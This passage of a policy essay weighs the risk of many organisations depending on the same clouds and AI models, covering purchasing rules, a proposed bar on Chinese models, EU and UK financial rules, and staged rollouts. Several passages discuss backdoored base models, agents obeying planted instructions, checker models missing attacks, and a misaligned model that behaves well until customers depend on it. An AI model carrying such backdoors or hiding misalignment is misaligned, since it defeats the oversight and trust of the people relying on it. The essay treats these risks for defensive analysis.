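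If a hosted model were found to be misaligned, its developer could withdraw every copy at once. OpenAI did this with the internal model behind most of the attack, but no customers were using that model. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks depended on would cause an outage, perhaps a larger one than Microsoft's in November 2026. A developer with only partial evidence of misalignment would therefore have a strong reason to wait, and the copies would keep their access in the meantime.

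## Can diversity be required or built in?

A developer could withdraw a misaligned model with less hesitation if its customers had an alternative ready. Few customers keep one, because they would have to pay for it and much of the benefit would go to other people.

### Why each buyer chooses the common product

Suppose each of a thousand organisations can save $10,000 a year by using the most popular product. Each one that does so extends the reach of a single exploit, adding $15,000 a year to the country's expected damage. The organisations buy from and sell to one another, so the damage is spread across all thousand, at $15 each. An organisation that joins the majority gains $10,000 and loses $15. Once all of them have joined, each saves $10,000 but bears $15,000 in expected damage. They would all be better off with variety, but any one that switched back alone would lose its $10,000 saving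 and reduce its own expected damage by only $15.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If each user added only $5,000 of damage, uniformity would be better for the country too. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a similar problem in their 2021 paper on algorithms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises their finding as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off.

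Some buyers have almost no alternative to a dominant cloud provider. CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage calls for government action grow louder* quotes Whittaker of the messenger Signal asking how the world reached a point where a global messaging service has "no realistic alternative" to AWS. PYMNTS reports that smaller clouds often lag technologically and that many businesses lack the staff to manage several suppliers.

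### Limits on what governments buy

A government can take the wider damage into account when it buys. The 50 percent ceiling proposed in 2003 was partly a purchasing rule, though no large government adopted it. Some European critics of the large cloud providers now propose a milder version, reserving part of government cloud spending for smaller providers.

Suppose the government runs 200 of the thousand organisations and moves 100 of them to a rarer product. It pays an extra $1 million a year and prevents $1.5 million in expected damage, but only $300,000 of that damage would have fallen on its own organisations. The rule is therefore worth its cost only if the government also counts the losses prevented at other organisations.

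Such a rule also has to account for the infrastructure behind each brand. An agency that leaves AWS for a smaller provider gains little if that provider rents its servers from AWS. Even deliberate separation can fail. Before its November outage, Microsoft had built separate gateways and divided them geographically, but they all had the same defect (Komaitis, 2026, *The Internet Is Decentralised. The Infrastructure We Depend On Is Not*).

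### Would barring Chinese models leave fewer families?

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed a purchasing rule that could reduce the variety of AI models in use. The rule, one of 12 recommendations in their report, would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

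The chairs fear a repeat of the problem with the Chinese telecoms suppliers Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment Congress eventually paid $5 billion to replace. A model is harder to trace than telecoms equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that someone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports a case in which the coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base from China's Moonshot AI, a fact that became public only after an outside developer recognised the base. A backdoor in such a base could end up in many products whose buyers think they have chosen different models.

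The report also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are a reason to worry about powerful open models but a weak argument for a purchasing ban, since attackers can download the models whether or not federal contractors use them.

Opponents had made their case in July, when a much broader ban seemed possible. Nearly 200 startups told the Trump administration that such a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They asked for targeted safeguards instead. Nvidia, Palantir and Meta signed another letter opposing "premature restrictions" on open-weight models in general, which they argued would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia,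 Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The signatories of both letters had money at stake, but the worry about market concentration is reasonable.

Suppose there are ten equally popular model families with no weaknesses in common, and a ban removes four. If the users of those four spread themselves evenly over the other six, an exploit for one family reaches 17 percent of users instead of 10. If they all split evenly between the two leading American families, an exploit for either of those reaches 30 percent.

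The real loss of variety would probably be smaller. The chairs accuse Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models through distillation, which tends to create shared weaknesses. If they are right, the banned families were never fully independent of the American ones.

Downloaded models do offer another kind of independence, because they keep running when an American company's hosted service fails. Access to future versions is less certain, since Beijing has proposed export controls that could cut it off. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing the world it can do so.

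How deeply a company builds a model into its systems may matter more than the model's origin. DoorDash, a delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each. It told the committees that it could abandon most uses almost immediately but would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system. Using many model families does not remove a company's dependence on one it cannot replace quickly.

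The proposed rule is narrower than the ban the startups feared, and it covers the places where a planted backdoor would do the most harm. A shared flaw would also do the most harm there, so the rule should come with replacements for the models it bans. The chairs call for American open-weight models, and the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) mentions the unattractive choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. New American models would restore variety only if their developers didn't train them on the outputs of existing models. The most useful recommendation is probably an "AI bill of materials" naming the models inside a product, which would help buyers avoid suspect models and accidental duplicates.

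### What financial regulators require

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. Before signing an important contract, a firm must consider whether it could replace the supplier, and it must plan how it would leave. DORA does not limit how many firms may use the same supplier.

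In November 2025, EU supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. They can fine a company for withholding information, but not for rejecting their recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using a supplier, but this could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that risk managers also doubted how far the list reaches into companies run from the United States.

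The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That shows how much firms depend on suppliers, but not how often they depend on the same ones. The law has not removed the problem, and the supervisors' autumn 2026 update still listed external dependencies among the financial system's key vulnerabilities (European Banking Authority, 2026, *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies*). In December, Clancy reported calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on poor patching by big technology companies (2026, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*).

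Britain's regime for critical third parties is similar. Once the Treasury designates a supplier, the Bank of England and the financial regulators can require it to test its resilience and report serious incidents. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

Both regimes mainly try to make the shared supplier safer. This follows the approach of *Systemically Important Technology*, a Texas Law Review article arguing that technology regulators overlook the damage a large firm's failure would cause, as financial regulators did before the 2008 crisis. Supervision alone does not create independence, but DORA's registers can show which banks rely on the same subcontractor. Without that information, nobody can tell whether two suppliers are really separate.

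Clearing houses face more direct pressure to diversify. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in a trade and pays one if the other can't. There are only a few, and a market can't quickly switch from one to another. Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, reports that risk officers and regulators see reliance on a few technology suppliers as a barrier to resilience.

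If two clouds are each down for 15 hours a year at unrelated times, a clearing house that can switch between them instantly will be without both for about 92 seconds a year on average. But if both clouds need the same login service and it fails for an hour a year, the clearing house is down for that hour, about 40 times as long. The clearing house also runs its own software on both clouds, so a flaw there could stop it on both. Using two clouds also means paying for extra engineers and constant copying of data, and it gives a thief another place to steal the records from.

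### Would splitting up or opening up the clouds help?

Mir wants governments to reduce reliance on a few clouds through antitrust law and interoperability requirements, which make it easier for different companies' systems to work together. After the AWS outage of October 2025, a letter to the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission similarly complained that many firms and government bodies rely on only one cloud provider, CyberScoop reports.

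Antitrust law is a poor tool for requiring diversity. It punishes the abuse of market power but doesn't require companies to be resilient, as ProMarket points out. In the Google Search case, a court found a monopoly but declined to order a breakup. Even a breakup could leave the technical problem in place. If a court split AWS into two companies, both would start with the same software and flaws, and would diverge only as their engineers made changes. ProMarket suggests regulating clouds like telephone companies, which must keep backup power and report outages. That might make each cloud more reliable without making the clouds more diverse.

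Interoperability helps customers leave a cloud company only if they want to. Regulators long focused on the fees that cloud companies charge customers for moving their data out. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, consider abolishing these fees harmless but unproductive, because the companies also bundle their products. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) goes further and proposes combining portable data with structural separation, which keeps a cloud company out of some related businesses. Separation could at least let customers use a company's servers without also having to take its login system. However, the tools that let a program run on any cloud can become shared components themselves, as LiteLLM did for AI models.

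### A second model as a checker

Companies can use a model from one family to check what an agent from another is about to do. Suppose the agent obeys 10 percent of planted instructions and the checker misses 10 percent of harmful actions overall. If their failures are independent, 1 percent of the attacks succeed. If the checker misses half of the attacks that fool the agent, 5 percent succeed. The checker still halves the number of successful attacks, but that number is five times what the company may expect.

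The less favourable figure may be more accurate, because models from unrelated companies often make the same mistakes and models grade similar models too generously. Brand is only a rough guide to which two models to combine, since the attacks that worked on Claude Haiku and Gemini failed on Claude Sonnet. A company should therefore measure how many attacks get past both models.

Checking an agent's actions adds expense and delay. If an agent takes 1,000 legitimate actions a day and the checker wrongly blocks 2 percent of them, that is 20 false alarms a day. The checker should have permission only to block actions, because if it can act on its own, it gives an attacker another way in.

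### Training models to fail differently

Cohen and colleagues studied mathematically whether a developer with one set of training data could produce several accurate yes-or-no models that rarely all fail on the same input. If each of *k* models has probability *q* of being wrong about a given input, independently of the others, all of them are wrong with probability *q*^*k*. For three models with *q* at 5 percent, that is 1 in 8,000.

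Training a model involves random choices, such as its starting weights, and some of these choices lead to wrong answers. Retraining with new random choices can fix those errors. But if the data contain nothing about a certain kind of case, every model trained on them is likely to get it wrong, even after retraining.

If a kind of case makes up 1 in 1,000 examples, a data set of 1,000 examples has a 37 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of containing none. Lowering that chance to 1 percent takes about 4,600 examples, and training more models on the original 1,000 doesn't lower it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that running several models gives "false security" on such cases unless independent data support them.

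For failures that come from random choices, they found help in an unexpected property. A training method is *pointwise replicable* if, with the random choices held fixed, two different data sets lead to the same answer on any given input with probability at least 1 − ρ. They proved that *k* training runs on one data set then all fail on the input with probability at most

(2*q* + √ρ)^*k*

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible data sets, provided *q* is below one half. With *q* at 5 percent, ρ at 1 percent and three models, the limit is 0.8 percent for at least 90 percent of data sets. That is higher than the 0.0125 percent for three independent models but much lower than the 5 percent for three identical ones.

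The guarantee requires a lot of data, because the amount needed grows roughly with 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to train each model on separate data, unless the developer needs replicability anyway. Each model is then less accurate than one trained on all the data, but the models are less likely to all fail together.

This result is purely theoretical, and it concerns accidental errors, not inputs that an attacker has searched for. It also assumes that separate data sets are independent, which is doubtful for AI companies, whose collections of Internet text overlap. Still, it suggests that buyers comparing two models could usefully ask what data each learned from that the other did not.

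### Releasing changes in stages

Software companies can create temporary variety by sending an update to a small group of machines first. If the update breaks those machines, the rest still have the old version. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike promised to release its data files this way. If the faulty file had gone to only 1 percent of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, 85,000 would have needed repair.

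The chance that a stage catches a fault depends on the stage's size and how often the fault appears. The table shows the chance that at least one machine in a stage has the fault.

| Machines affected by the fault | Stage of 1,000 | Stage of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 4.9% |

A staged rollout also works only if someone notices the problem before the next stage starts. The defect behind Microsoft's November outage stayed hidden for months, so no reasonable schedule would have exposed it, and attackers can delay the damage on purpose, as those behind NotPetya did.

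Staging a security patch is also risky, because an attacker who obtains the patch from the first group of machines may have an exploit ready before most other machines are patched. Stages for urgent patches therefore need to last only minutes or hours, which is long enough to catch an immediate crash but few other faults.

AI developers can release a new model to a small share of users in the same way. This could reveal a model that often misbehaves in ordinary use, but it would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody types, or a misaligned model that behaves well until most customers depend on it.
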